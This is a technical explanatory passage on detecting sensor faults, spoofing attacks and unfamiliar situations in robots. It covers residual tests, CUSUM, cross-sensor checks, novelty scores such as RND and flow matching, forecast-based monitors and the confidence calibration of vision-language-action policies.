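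Some sensible responses to a bad sensor also reduce its residual. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, suggests raising the sensor's assumed noise $R$ so that the filter gives it less weight, or having the filter estimate the sensor's bias as well. Either can keep a robot working safely, but the sensor would then appear to recover if $d_t$ were the only quantity monitored. The assumed noise and the estimated bias therefore need their own limits.

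### What accumulating residuals gains

In the example without the ceiling camera, a three-sigma gate would take about 130 readings on average to raise an alarm, by which time the estimated position would be more than a metre out. The textbook CUSUM would take about 30.

A simpler method adds up the squared, scaled residuals over a window of $T$ readings. The survey *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) explains that this sum has a chi-squared distribution with $T$ degrees of freedom when the system is running normally, so its average is $T$. For 20 readings, the average is 20 and the 99% limit is 37.6.

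If the cart's scanner has a constant offset of 7.5 cm, or one and a half standard deviations, the sum averages 65 and exceeds the limit about 98% of the time. A gate on single readings, with the same 1% chance of a false alarm over 20 readings, would catch the offset only about 38% of the time. But squaring discards the sign of each residual, which would help reveal a small offset that always points the same way. For example, an offset of 2.8 cm raises the average sum only from 20 to about 26, well below the limit.

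Windows also react slowly if most of their readings predate the change. The survey describes a weighted sum in which recent readings count more. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends a moving average of $d_t$ for each sensor, which can expose slow degradation such as the haze on the inspection arm's lens.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several suspicious readings in a row. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection*, a robot's label changes from healthy to suspect after a set number of consecutive suspicious readings, and to faulty after a larger number. It moves back towards healthy only after a run of normal readings. This works for faults that keep readings above the detection threshold, but a drift near the threshold keeps producing normal readings that restart the count.

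### Tests on robots, drones and cars

Much of the evidence on detection delay comes from security research, in which experimenters change a signal at a known moment. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, fitted a linear model of each vehicle's motion to recordings of 20 missions. In operation, the model starts from the measured state and runs without sensor updates for a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle, so bad readings during the window can't affect the prediction. The monitor averages the squared differences between predicted and measured values. At the end of each window, it clears the total and restarts the model from the measured state.

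Restarting stops small modelling errors from building up, but it also erases evidence of a slow fault. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaces the windows with CUSUM and the linear model with the nonlinear equations of flight. It first estimates quantities such as the drone's mass and rotor thrust from recorded flights. Better predictions leave smaller residuals in normal operation, so the threshold can be lower.

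*Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) tested a monitor on Khepera, a small wheeled robot with three sensors. The monitor needed only one of the sensors to be reliable.

| Study | Platform | What the experimenters changed | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploiting Physical Dynamics* | Khepera robot | Sensor readings and motor signals | 0.40 s on average | Under 1% on average |
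| Choi and colleagues | 11 combinations of vehicle and software, some simulated | Sensor readings, motor signals and control settings | 0.2 s on average | None in 20 normal missions for each |
| Quinonez and colleagues | Drone | GPS position | 0.2 s | Under 2% with nearly all attacks detected |
| Quinonez and colleagues | Model car | Camera image | 0.1 s | No single figure |

These delays are short partly because the changes were large and sudden. In the car test, the false image shifted the lane by half a metre. Choi and colleagues found longer delays when the effect took time to build up, with 0.6 seconds for false GPS on a rover and 1.1 seconds for a corrupted control setting on a drone.

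The two vehicle studies report very different false-alarm rates. Choi and colleagues had no false alarms in 220 normal missions, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4% per mission. Quinonez and colleagues ran Choi's method on their own drone and lowered its threshold until it caught almost every attack, which gave a false-alarm rate of around 40%. Both results can be true, because a monitor can easily avoid false alarms if it only has to catch large attacks. Quinonez and colleagues were also comparing Choi's method with one they had developed themselves.

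Wind can produce residuals without a fault. The controller changes the rotor speeds to hold the drone in place, but a model that does not include wind predicts that those speeds will move it. In simulation, gusts caused false alarms in Quinonez and colleagues' monitor until the researchers added a wind sensor and included its readings in the model. Choi and colleagues saw only small errors in winds below 25 metres per second, which is storm force, but the errors rose sharply at 30.

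A software update can have a similar effect. Choi and colleagues took a model fitted to a drone with one control program and applied it to the same type of drone with another. The model's predictions no longer matched the drone's movements, although nothing was broken. The mismatch is a useful alarm for someone watching for changes in behaviour, but it is not a sensor fault, and the engineers would have to refit the model after each such update.

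Slow changes are more like ordinary sensor drift, and there is less evidence about them. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites a monitor by Kujur and colleagues that adds up small discrepancies between satellite and inertial navigation. The monitor detected slow deviations of centimetres in less than 60 seconds, while the detection times in the table are fractions of a second.

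Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, also look for gradual changes in a car's position as measured by satellite. They compare the distance between successive satellite-derived positions with the distance implied by the car's other motion sensors, scale the difference by its covariance, and subtract the normal level. They add the remainder to a running total in which older evidence counts for less. A small neural network combines this total with the current difference and its rate of change. The alarm sounds only after several suspicious steps in a row.

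On one dataset, the detector had an AUROC of 0.9932, so it almost always gave a moment with false signals a higher score than a normal one. AUROC does not measure detection delay, and the method depends on the motion sensors being reliable.

Natural faults are harder to study. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) used recordings of drones with damaged blades, but the damage was present from take-off to landing, so the researchers could not measure a detection delay. One of the datasets had only 18 flights. Kabaoglu and Sariel collected 1,396 real flight logs, totalling more than 52 hours, without adding artificial faults. They note that it can take hundreds of flights to encounter a single natural anomaly.

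### Cameras, lidar and radar

Different kinds of sensor have different weaknesses, so they are useful checks on each other. Radar, for example, can pick up echoes that arrive by several paths. Gadd notes that an obstructed view badly affects cameras and lasers but has little effect on radar. Rain on a lens is therefore likely to make the camera disagree with the radar.

To compare sensors, a program has to express their data in a common form. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes comparing depth measurements, or the objects and occupied areas that each sensor places on an overhead map. The program then uses the degree of agreement to help decide how much weight to give each sensor. A sensor's own confidence is not enough to set that weight, because a sensor under attack can give a wrong output with high confidence.

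*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) considers distrusting any object that only the camera or only the lidar detects, as a defence against false lidar objects, but warns that this could be dangerous in low light. A camera may miss a real obstacle in the dark that the lidar detects clearly, and a vehicle that dismissed the lidar's detection as false could drive into it. The check needs to account for what each sensor can detect in the current conditions, and should give little weight to a camera's failure to detect an object at night.

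### Why it takes a third source to find the faulty sensor

If the ceiling camera and the laser scanner give positions for the cart that are 15 cm apart, either sensor could be wrong. The residual is the same size in both cases, so it can't identify the faulty sensor, and more readings from the same two sensors only make the disagreement more certain. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion* acknowledges this limit for cameras and radar.

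A third position estimate, such as one from the cart's wheels, gives three pairwise differences instead of one. If the scanner is wrong, it will disagree with both the camera and the wheels, while those two still agree with each other. This reasoning works as long as only one source is wrong and the sources fail independently.

The third source can be a different kind of sensor. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, a thermal camera could settle a conflict between lidar and an ordinary camera, because it would record only the background temperature where a false object seemed to be. A prediction of where an object should be, based on its earlier movement, can also help. The Khepera monitor used the robot's physical dynamics in this way, so it did not need a majority of the sensors to be working correctly.

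Some systems decide in advance which source to trust when sensors disagree. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), each robot receives data along a main path and a backup path. It tests whether the main data are statistically consistent with the backup data and can switch to the backup if they are not. This is quick, but a fault in the backup would also look like a fault in the main path.

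Once a monitor has identified the bad sensor, the robot can carry on without it for a while. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) replaces a compromised sensor's readings with predictions from a physical model, and recovery improves when the remaining uncompromised sensors also contribute. However, in a simulated balancing task, *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that methods relying on Kalman predictions did worse when attacks were long or affected several sensors.

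Stopping may be better if nobody can tell which sensor is wrong. In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues that no single sensor should determine a physical action, and that a machine whose sensors conflict should move to a safer state. ESET sells security products, but the advice follows from the fact that when two sensors disagree, at least one must be wrong. That is enough reason to slow the cart down, even if nobody knows which sensor to repair.

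### Clock and calibration errors

Two healthy sensors can disagree because their clocks are out of sync. If the cart travels at 1.5 metres per second and the scanner's timestamps are a tenth of a second late, the two positions differ by 15 cm, enough to reach the gate. This difference disappears when the cart stops and changes direction when the cart reverses, so engineers can recognise a clock error by comparing the residual with the speed.

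A calibration error, by contrast, remains when the cart is standing still. If the ceiling camera turns by one degree, an object five metres away appears to move by almost 9 cm. The alarm is worth having even though the camera itself still works, because the robot's behaviour may deviate if the policy uses its images.

Sabir and colleagues use a pair of measurements only if both are available and match in time. Otherwise they mark the pair as invalid and add no new evidence, so that missing data isn't mistaken for perfect agreement. *Progress-Based Fault Detection* similarly suspends new fault warnings when the filter's uncertainty is too high. A robot whose clocks are often wrong would spend much of its time without a working monitor, so a high share of invalid pairs should also trigger an alarm.

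### Faults that affect all the sensors

Agreement between sensors is reassuring only if they can fail separately. Two of the three inertial units on the drone in *LIVE-RIS* are on a board with temperature control and vibration protection. A fault in that board would not necessarily affect the third unit, which is mounted directly on the flight controller. Faults would be harder to detect with three identical units side by side, because the same heat or vibration could shift all their readings together and leave the differences close to zero.

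*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which false satellite signals move the reported position of every drone in a swarm by the same amount. The distances between the drones remain correct, so comparing the drones with each other cannot reveal the attack. Detection needs an independent reference to the outside world, which some of the drones in the study had. When all these references drifted in the same direction as the false signals, a simple residual check had a detection rate of only 0.12. Using a period known to be free of attack as a baseline raised the rate to 0.97. An owner without such a period, perhaps because the fault predates the engineers' acceptance of the robot, would not get this benefit.

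Using different kinds of sensor does not guarantee that their errors are independent either. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated false objects that matched in the camera and lidar data of 400 street scenes, and these deceived a perception model in 85.5% of cases.

### Changes that stay below the threshold

Any threshold will miss some changes that are too small or too slow, whether they come from ordinary wear or from an attacker trying to stay below it. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to set chi-squared and CUSUM thresholds for a chosen false-alarm rate, and calculates how far an attack that never raises an alarm could push the system.

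Quinonez and colleagues made a similar measurement on a drone. They compared how far an undetected manipulation could move the drone, at most, in 35 seconds with the expected time between false alarms. Their monitor allowed much smaller deviations than the older monitor. In a 20-second test of the altitude reading, the drone crashed without the older monitor raising an alarm. With the newer monitor, an undetected manipulation shifted the drone only slowly, and the drone returned to its intended height afterwards.

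## Situations and movements unlike the training data

When a new type of housing arrives on the inspection arm's belt, the camera and the joint sensors still agree because both are working, so a residual test raises no alarm. But the policy now has to choose movements for a shape that may not be in its training data. To detect this, a monitor needs a record of normal data and a score for how far a new observation is from it. The score can use the embedding of the camera image or compare the robot's movement with a forecast.

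### Distance to the training examples

The simplest monitor stores the embeddings from accepted rollouts and finds the one closest to the new embedding. If $z$ is the new embedding and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the stored ones, the nearest-neighbour score is

$$s_{\text{NN}} = \min_i \lVert z - z_i \rVert .$$

*Adapting by Analogy* (2025) instead compares the directions of embeddings using cosine similarity, $z \cdot z_i / (\lVert z \rVert \lVert z_i \rVert)$, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity is too low, the robot asks an expert for an instruction before it acts. The paper's formula takes the minimum over the training examples, which would select the least similar one, but a nearest-neighbour comparison needs the maximum.

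Comparing every new image with every stored one is slow. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a faster version that compresses the embeddings, groups the stored ones into 64 clusters and measures the distance from each new one to the nearest cluster centre.

Plain distance treats all the numbers in an embedding alike, although some vary much more than others in normal running. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the normal embeddings:

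$$s_{\text{M}}^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the normalised innovation squared in a Kalman filter. Suppose an embedding has two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 1 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and the same deviation in the second adds 4.

This works best if the normal embeddings form a single cloud. The arm's embeddings probably form several, such as one for reaching towards the belt and one for turning a housing in front of the camera, and the overall mean may not resemble any of them. The covariance also takes a lot of data to estimate. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, each observation was a list of 6,732 numbers, so engineers would need more than 6,732 frames before they could even invert $\Sigma$.

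### Likelihood under a learned density

A neural network can learn a distribution with many clouds, and a monitor can then treat improbable observations as unfamiliar. FAIL-Detect, the system that Xu and colleagues developed, does this with *flow matching*, a method that trains a network to move points from one distribution to another. In training, the program takes an observation $O$, draws random noise $Z$ from a standard bell curve, and picks a point $O[s] = O + s(Z - O)$ on the straight line between them. The network $f$ learns the direction of the line:

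$$f(O[s], s) \approx Z - O .$$

For a new observation, a single step gives an estimate of the matching noise, and its squared length is the score, which Xu and colleagues call *logpZO*:

$$Z_O = O + f(O, 0), \qquad s_{\text{logpZO}} = \lVert Z_O \rVert^2 .$$

The density of the noise is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert Z \rVert^2/2)$, so a $Z_O$ with a large norm has a low density. Calculating the probability of the observation itself would require summing a quantity along the whole path, and this sum is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data.

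More simply, the score largely measures the network's error at the start of the line. The best possible output there is $-O$, which makes $Z_O$ zero, because the noise is independent of the observation and averages zero. The error will usually be larger on inputs unlike the network's training data.

This may be an advantage, because true likelihoods can be misleading. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) notes that deep generative models sometimes assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to complex inputs from their own training data.

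### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) uses a network's errors on new inputs deliberately. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced it to reward learning programs for reaching states they had rarely visited. It needs two networks. The target $g$ has random weights that never change, and the predictor $f_\theta$ learns to reproduce the target's outputs on normal data. The score is the predictor's error:

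$$s_{\text{RND}}(O) = \lVert f_\theta(O) - g(O) \rVert .$$

The target's outputs have no meaning, but they give a fixed answer for every input, so nobody has to label any data. The 2018 paper tested the idea by training a predictor on many images of one class and a varying number from a second class. The predictor's error on new images from the second class fell as the number of training examples from that class increased.

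The paper acknowledges that a perfect predictor would match the target on every input and so never flag anything new. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the method depends on choosing suitable random weights and that the signal fades as the predictor adapts. Fading matters less for a monitor if the engineers freeze the predictor after training. But if they retrained it every week on recent rollouts, the monitor would gradually stop flagging the haze on the inspection arm's lens.

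The score also has no natural unit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) describes it as an unnormalised distance without a clear interpretation. A score of 0.8 might be unusually high for one pair of networks and ordinary for another, so engineers have to set the threshold using recorded rollouts.

### Comparing the scores on robots

Xu and colleagues tested these scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They used successful rollouts to set a threshold that varied over time, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Their version of RND scored the planned actions together with the observation.

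In simulation, logpZO was among the three most accurate of nine scores in 11 of 16 comparisons, RND in 10, and the distance to the nearest cluster in 3. On the real robot, they were in the top three in 9, 8 and 7 of 12 comparisons, respectively. The learned scores, logpZO and RND, therefore had a clear advantage over the cluster distance in simulation and a small one on the real robot, where each test had at most 50 rollouts.

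The best score for each test had an average *balanced accuracy* of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. These averages overstate the accuracy an owner can expect, because the researchers knew which score had done best in each test, whereas an owner has to choose one beforehand.

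Alarms often coincided with a visible event, such as a part slipping from the gripper. This makes them easy to interpret, but an alarm that goes off as the part slips is too late to prevent the slip.

### Forecasting the robot's movement

Another way to detect unfamiliar behaviour is to forecast how the body will move and score the miss. A model trained on normal movement predicts the next state $\hat{x}_{t+1}$, such as the joint angles and speeds, from recent states and commands:

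$$e_{t+1} = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat{x}_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

This is the same idea as a Kalman filter's residual, except that a learned model replaces the equations of motion. A monitor that uses only joint readings might detect a stiff joint quickly, but it would not react to a new type of housing until the arm moved differently.

Munn and colleagues developed RAPT to monitor the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, 50 times a second. A network trained on normal runs in simulation outputs an expected value $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of about 140 body-sensor readings. For walking, it forecasts the next reading. For dancing and throwing, it instead reconstructs the current reading from a compressed summary of the recent ones. Each reading $o_i$ gets its own score, the negative logarithm of its likelihood:

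$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma_i^2 + \frac{(o_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \text{constant}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives less weight to readings that are normally noisy.

RAPT checks 140 readings 50 times a second, which makes 7,000 comparisons a second. Even if each comparison had only a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, there would be a false alarm every two or three minutes, so the thresholds have to be loose. The robot first runs normally for a short time while RAPT records the highest score for each reading. RAPT then raises an alarm if any reading's score exceeds its recorded maximum by five standard deviations, or if the average score over all readings exceeds its own maximum by three. A separate check raises an alarm if any reading goes well outside its normal range.

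In simulation, Munn and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.5%, or one normal episode in 200. They injected 15 kinds of fault, including sensor errors, changed physics and communication problems. RAPT with the range check detected an average of 72% of the faulty episodes, compared with 38% for the best competing method.

The evidence from the real robot is weaker. The researchers pushed the robot, attached loads, changed its footwear and had it walk on soft ground. RAPT and the range check together detected 18 of 24 such disturbances. RAPT alone detected 16 and the range check alone 15, so the learned model added little to the much simpler range check. There were no false alarms in three normal runs, but three runs cannot confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, because the same result would be compatible with a rate as high as 60%.

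Calibrating on the real robot removes harmless differences between simulation and hardware, but it can also hide an existing fault. Still, while setting up the robot, the researchers used RAPT to find badly tuned wrist controls that the range check had missed.

Separate scores for each reading also help to locate a problem. Munn and colleagues compared 48 versions of the monitor. Those that used the highest single score detected 54% of faults on average, compared with 40% for those that used the mean. A fault in one wrist changes only a few readings, so averaging them with more than a hundred normal ones makes the fault harder to detect.

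After an alarm, RAPT calculates how much each reading contributed to the score over the previous 200 steps, or four seconds. Contributions concentrated just before the alarm suggest a sudden shock, while contributions spread over the whole period suggest gradual degradation. A language model then uses this pattern and the joint movements to choose among 21 possible causes. It named the right cause in 12 of 16 real failures, and in 14 when it also had a camera image. With so few cases, the true accuracy without the image could be from about 50% to 90%. The test included only failures that RAPT had detected.

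### Scoring a forecast before its time has passed

A forecast error is available only after the forecast period has passed. Isaku and colleagues avoid this wait with a *digital twin*, a model that runs alongside a robot and receives its latest data. The twin forecasts the next $h$ states, $\hat{y}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{t+h}$, and a small additional network tries to reproduce that forecast as $\tilde{y}$. The score is the difference between the two:

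$$e_{\text{recon}} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \lVert \tilde{y}_{t+i} - \hat{y}_{t+i} \rVert^2 .$$

The additional network has learned to reproduce normal forecasts, so a large reproduction error suggests that the forecast is unusual. For a ferry in the study, a forecast covered 60 readings at one per second, so the reproduction error could be available up to a minute earlier than the forecast error. It still can't reveal a disturbance that has not yet affected the data.

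Isaku and colleagues tested both scores in simulation. The ferry faced wind, waves and currents, and an office robot received noisy position and speed readings for 80 seconds. The table shows the results. F1 combines the share of disturbed periods detected with the share of alarms that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Robot and score | AUROC | False alarms when 95% of disturbed periods are detected | F1 at the chosen threshold |
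|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry, reconstruction error | 0.975 | 4.9% | 0.94 |
| Ferry, forecast error | 0.954 | 7.3% | 0.64 |
| Office robot, reconstruction error | 0.965 | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| Office robot, forecast error | 0.966 | 12.0% | 0.84 |

The two scores separated normal from disturbed periods about equally well. The large difference in F1 for the ferry comes mainly from a badly placed threshold for the forecast error, which better calibration might fix. For the office robot, however, the reconstruction error gave about half as many false alarms as the forecast error at the same detection rate. These measures do not show how soon either score reacted after a disturbance began.

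The twin also ranks the states by how badly the network reproduces them. For the ferry, roll angle and roll rate were often near the top, as expected in wind and waves. Isaku and colleagues tried to collect abnormal data from a real robot, but adding faults to its sensors or motors was difficult and potentially unsafe.

### Slow drift and periodic drift

The disturbances in these tests were fairly strong. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied how slowly a sensor could drift without a forecast-based monitor noticing. Hong trained policies for four simulated walking robots and a *world model* for each, which forecasts the next state from the current state and action. After 300 normal steps, the velocity readings drifted for up to 700 more. In one set of tests the offset grew steadily, and in the other it swung back and forth every 100 steps:

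$$\text{steady: } \varepsilon t, \qquad \text{periodic: } \varepsilon \sin(2\pi t/100).$$

Hong tried three kinds of detector on the forecast error. One tracked the error's running average, another tracked its variance, and the third compared individual errors with a high percentile of normal errors.

For steady drift, the detection rate jumped from about 0% to about 100% once $\varepsilon$ passed a threshold. For a robot called HalfCheetah, this threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the settings of the average-based detector. Below it, the drift stayed within the normal variation of the forecast error. A larger world model forecast more accurately but did not lower the threshold, because the detector measured each error relative to the normal spread of errors, which had also shrunk.

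The threshold also depends on the length of the test. Over 700 steps, a drift of 0.0003 per step adds up to an offset of 0.21, and a drift of 0.004 per step adds up to 2.8. A drift too slow to detect in a short run could therefore become detectable in a longer one, as long as the monitor keeps comparing new data with the original baseline.

None of the detectors responded to periodic drift, even at the highest tested $\varepsilon$, 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out over each cycle. This explanation is incomplete because the forecast error is squared, so deviations in both directions should increase it, and because the percentile detector did not average over a cycle.

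A more likely explanation is that the same offset affects both the reading from which the model forecasts and the next reading, with which the monitor compares the forecast. If the model carries the offset forward, most of it disappears in the subtraction, and only its change over one step remains. For the periodic drift, that change is at most

$$\frac{2\pi}{100}\,\varepsilon \approx 0.063\,\varepsilon .$$

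With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the change is about 0.03. Its square is about 0.001, which is smaller than the normal squared error of even Hopper, the robot with the most accurate world model (about 0.002). A Kalman filter that follows a drifting sensor has a similar weakness. In both cases, a second, independent sensor would help because it would reveal the whole offset.

Hong also compared the two kinds of drift at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The steady drift raised the power of the forecast error to about 200 times its normal level, while the periodic drift left it nearly unchanged. However, the steady offset could reach 7 by the end of the run, and the periodic one never exceeded 0.01. These detectors missed the periodic offsets tested, but that is weak evidence for Hong's broader claim that periodic drift is fundamentally invisible to forecast-based monitors.

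Some drift made the robot fall before any detector could react. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the one-legged Hopper fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper already fell in about half of its runs with almost no drift. CUSUM did not solve this, because with these forecast errors it raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Hong attributes the false alarms to changes in the errors' statistics during normal running.

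### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

The main objection to scoring unfamiliarity is that a policy may cope with a new scene and fail in a familiar one, as Agia's box-closing policy did. How well a policy copes also depends on the task. When the camera moved up by 10 cm partway through a rollout in Xu and colleagues' simulations, one policy's success rate fell from 98% to 84% at putting a can in a bin and from 77% to 53% at assembling a frame from several parts.

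Robots also often fail in familiar scenes. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, recorded 43 failures in 100 simulated episodes with unaltered images. *EqC* (2026) lists slipping contact, hidden objects and accumulating control errors among the usual causes. It argues that a person should take over when the policy is failing, whether or not the scene looks familiar.

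A change in the input becomes a less reliable sign of failure as policies improve. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, conclude that it is not reliable by itself for modern policies trained on many tasks. Such policies may do well on some new tasks and fail completely on others.

A detector can measure novelty in the policy's own embedding, so that details the policy ignores do not raise the score. Römer and colleagues did this in 2025 to predict failures, using random network distillation (RND), and found that reusing the policy's encoder also let them train the predictor on a small dataset. But an encoder can still register changes the policy can cope with, such as a new colour. Xu and colleagues also used image features trained together with the policy. When they calibrated only on the original scenes and then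 crumpled the towel or changed its colour, most of their methods did worse, and at times nearly every successful rollout caused an alarm.

The other reply is to require novelty to persist. Römer and colleagues argue that policies often recover from a brief unfamiliar moment, while several in a row lead to errors that build up. That is why their running total covers only the last $w$ times the policy planned, where $h$ is the number of actions between plans:

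$$\eta_t = \sum_{k=0}^{w-1} s_{\text{RND}}(O_{t-kh}).$$

Suppose the normal score for the inspection arm is about 1, the window covers five plans and the threshold for the sum of their scores is 10. A flash of glare that scores 4 once raises the sum from 5 to 8, which doesn't trigger an alarm. An unfamiliar housing that scores 2.5 each time triggers one at the fourth plan. Ignoring the glare in this way delays the alarm for the housing by three plans.

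Persistence filters out glare or a passing hand, but not a harmless change that lasts, such as a towel in a new colour. For these, Römer and colleagues rely on their second condition, uncertain actions.

Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these alarms may not have been false. Successful rollouts in the changed scenes were often slow or jerky, so the robot's behaviour had changed even though it completed the task. The detectors did better when recalibrated on successful rollouts from the new scene. However, recalibrating this way treats the slower, jerkier movement as normal, so somebody should watch those rollouts before using them to set a threshold.

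## Shifts in the model's confidence

A policy can still succeed in an unfamiliar scene, so a monitor would ideally measure how certain the model is of its own output. Many models already produce a number that resembles certainty, but its meaning depends on how the model generates that output.

### What confidence means in each kind of model

Suppose the factory adds a defect classifier, a network that labels each image of a housing "cracked" or "sound". It calculates a score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

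$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 3 for "cracked" and 1 for "sound" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The confidence is the larger of the two.

Some VLAs write actions as tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA outputs seven tokens for each action: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each token stands for a narrow range of values, and the model gives every possible token a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, turn these into one number by averaging the probabilities of the chosen tokens over the $D$ dimensions of the action:

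$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)}.$$

Zollo and Zemel test whether the model's confidence in its next small movement can be used to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed, which the model never learned to predict.

Diffusion and flow-matching policies do not provide such probabilities. They start from random noise and turn it into an action chunk over several steps. A program can run the policy repeatedly from different noise and measure the spread of the resulting chunks. Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that this spread mainly reflects the variety of actions that are plausible under one fixed model. *LM-X* (2026) instead trains a flow-matching policy to output a variance with each step towards the action. The variance estimates the likely size of the policy's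 error, but the paper does not claim that this estimate makes unfamiliar situations safe.

### Calibration

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. This is a different matter from setting a monitor's threshold, which engineers also call calibration. If $C$ is the reported confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, perfect calibration means that

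$$\mathbb{P}(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

For example, 80% of the rollouts with a confidence of 0.8 should succeed. Suppose the inspection arm completes 100 rollouts and reports only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Rollouts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |

The arm is overconfident at 0.9 and calibrated at 0.6. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighting each group by its number of rollouts, which here gives $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

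A score with a low ECE can still be useless for detecting failures. If the arm reported its overall success rate of 0.72 for every rollout, the ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the score to tell which rollouts were likely to fail and which were likely to succeed. The AUROC would be 0.5, compared with 0.62 for the scores in the table.

The *Brier score* reflects both properties. It is the mean of $(c - y)^2$, so lower is better. Here it is 0.198 for the two-level confidence and 0.202 for the constant. Always reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

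Engineers can correct overconfidence with *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth curve from reported confidence to observed success. The curve might lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.8. But a single rising curve keeps the rollouts in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate curve for each dimension of the action, because gripper commands appear in almost every training example and large wrist rotations appear much less often.

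### Measures of uncertainty

*Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

*Entropy* is zero when one token has all the probability and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when two tokens have half each. The *negative log-likelihood*, $-\ln p$, uses only the probability $p$ of the chosen token. It is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood over several tokens.

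*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) describes entropy and perplexity as common measures of confidence, but cites evidence that treating all entropy signals alike is not the best approach. Averaging over a long rollout can hide brief uncertainty. If the model's confidence is low for five steps while the gripper closes and high for the other 195, those five steps barely change the average, even though they may decide the outcome.

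All these measures come from a single model, so they can't show whether its training data settled what to do. For that it helps to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is variation in the data, for example because the people who recorded the demonstrations sometimes went left and sometimes right. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself, which more training data would reduce. With $\theta$ for the model's weights and $x$ for the observation, the variance of an action $a$ splits into the two:

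$$\text{Var}(a \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The usual way to estimate the epistemic part is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and to differ elsewhere. Training several large VLAs from scratch would cost too much, so researchers have looked for cheaper versions.

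In their 2026 work on flow-matching policies, Römer and colleagues take one trained policy and fine-tune two copies on the same data in different random orders. At each step from noise to action, a flow-matching policy calculates a velocity, the direction and speed in which to move the unfinished chunk. The monitor compares the two copies' velocities $v^1$ and $v^2$ along the way:

$$\text{disagreement} = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v^1_s - v^2_s \rVert^2 \, ds.$$

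Here $s$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, so differences near the end count most. For ideal velocities, this integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' action distributions. In the real-robot tests, using two copies added 89 milliseconds to the time for each plan, and using four added 251. Balanced accuracy was 0.73 with two copies and 0.78 with four.

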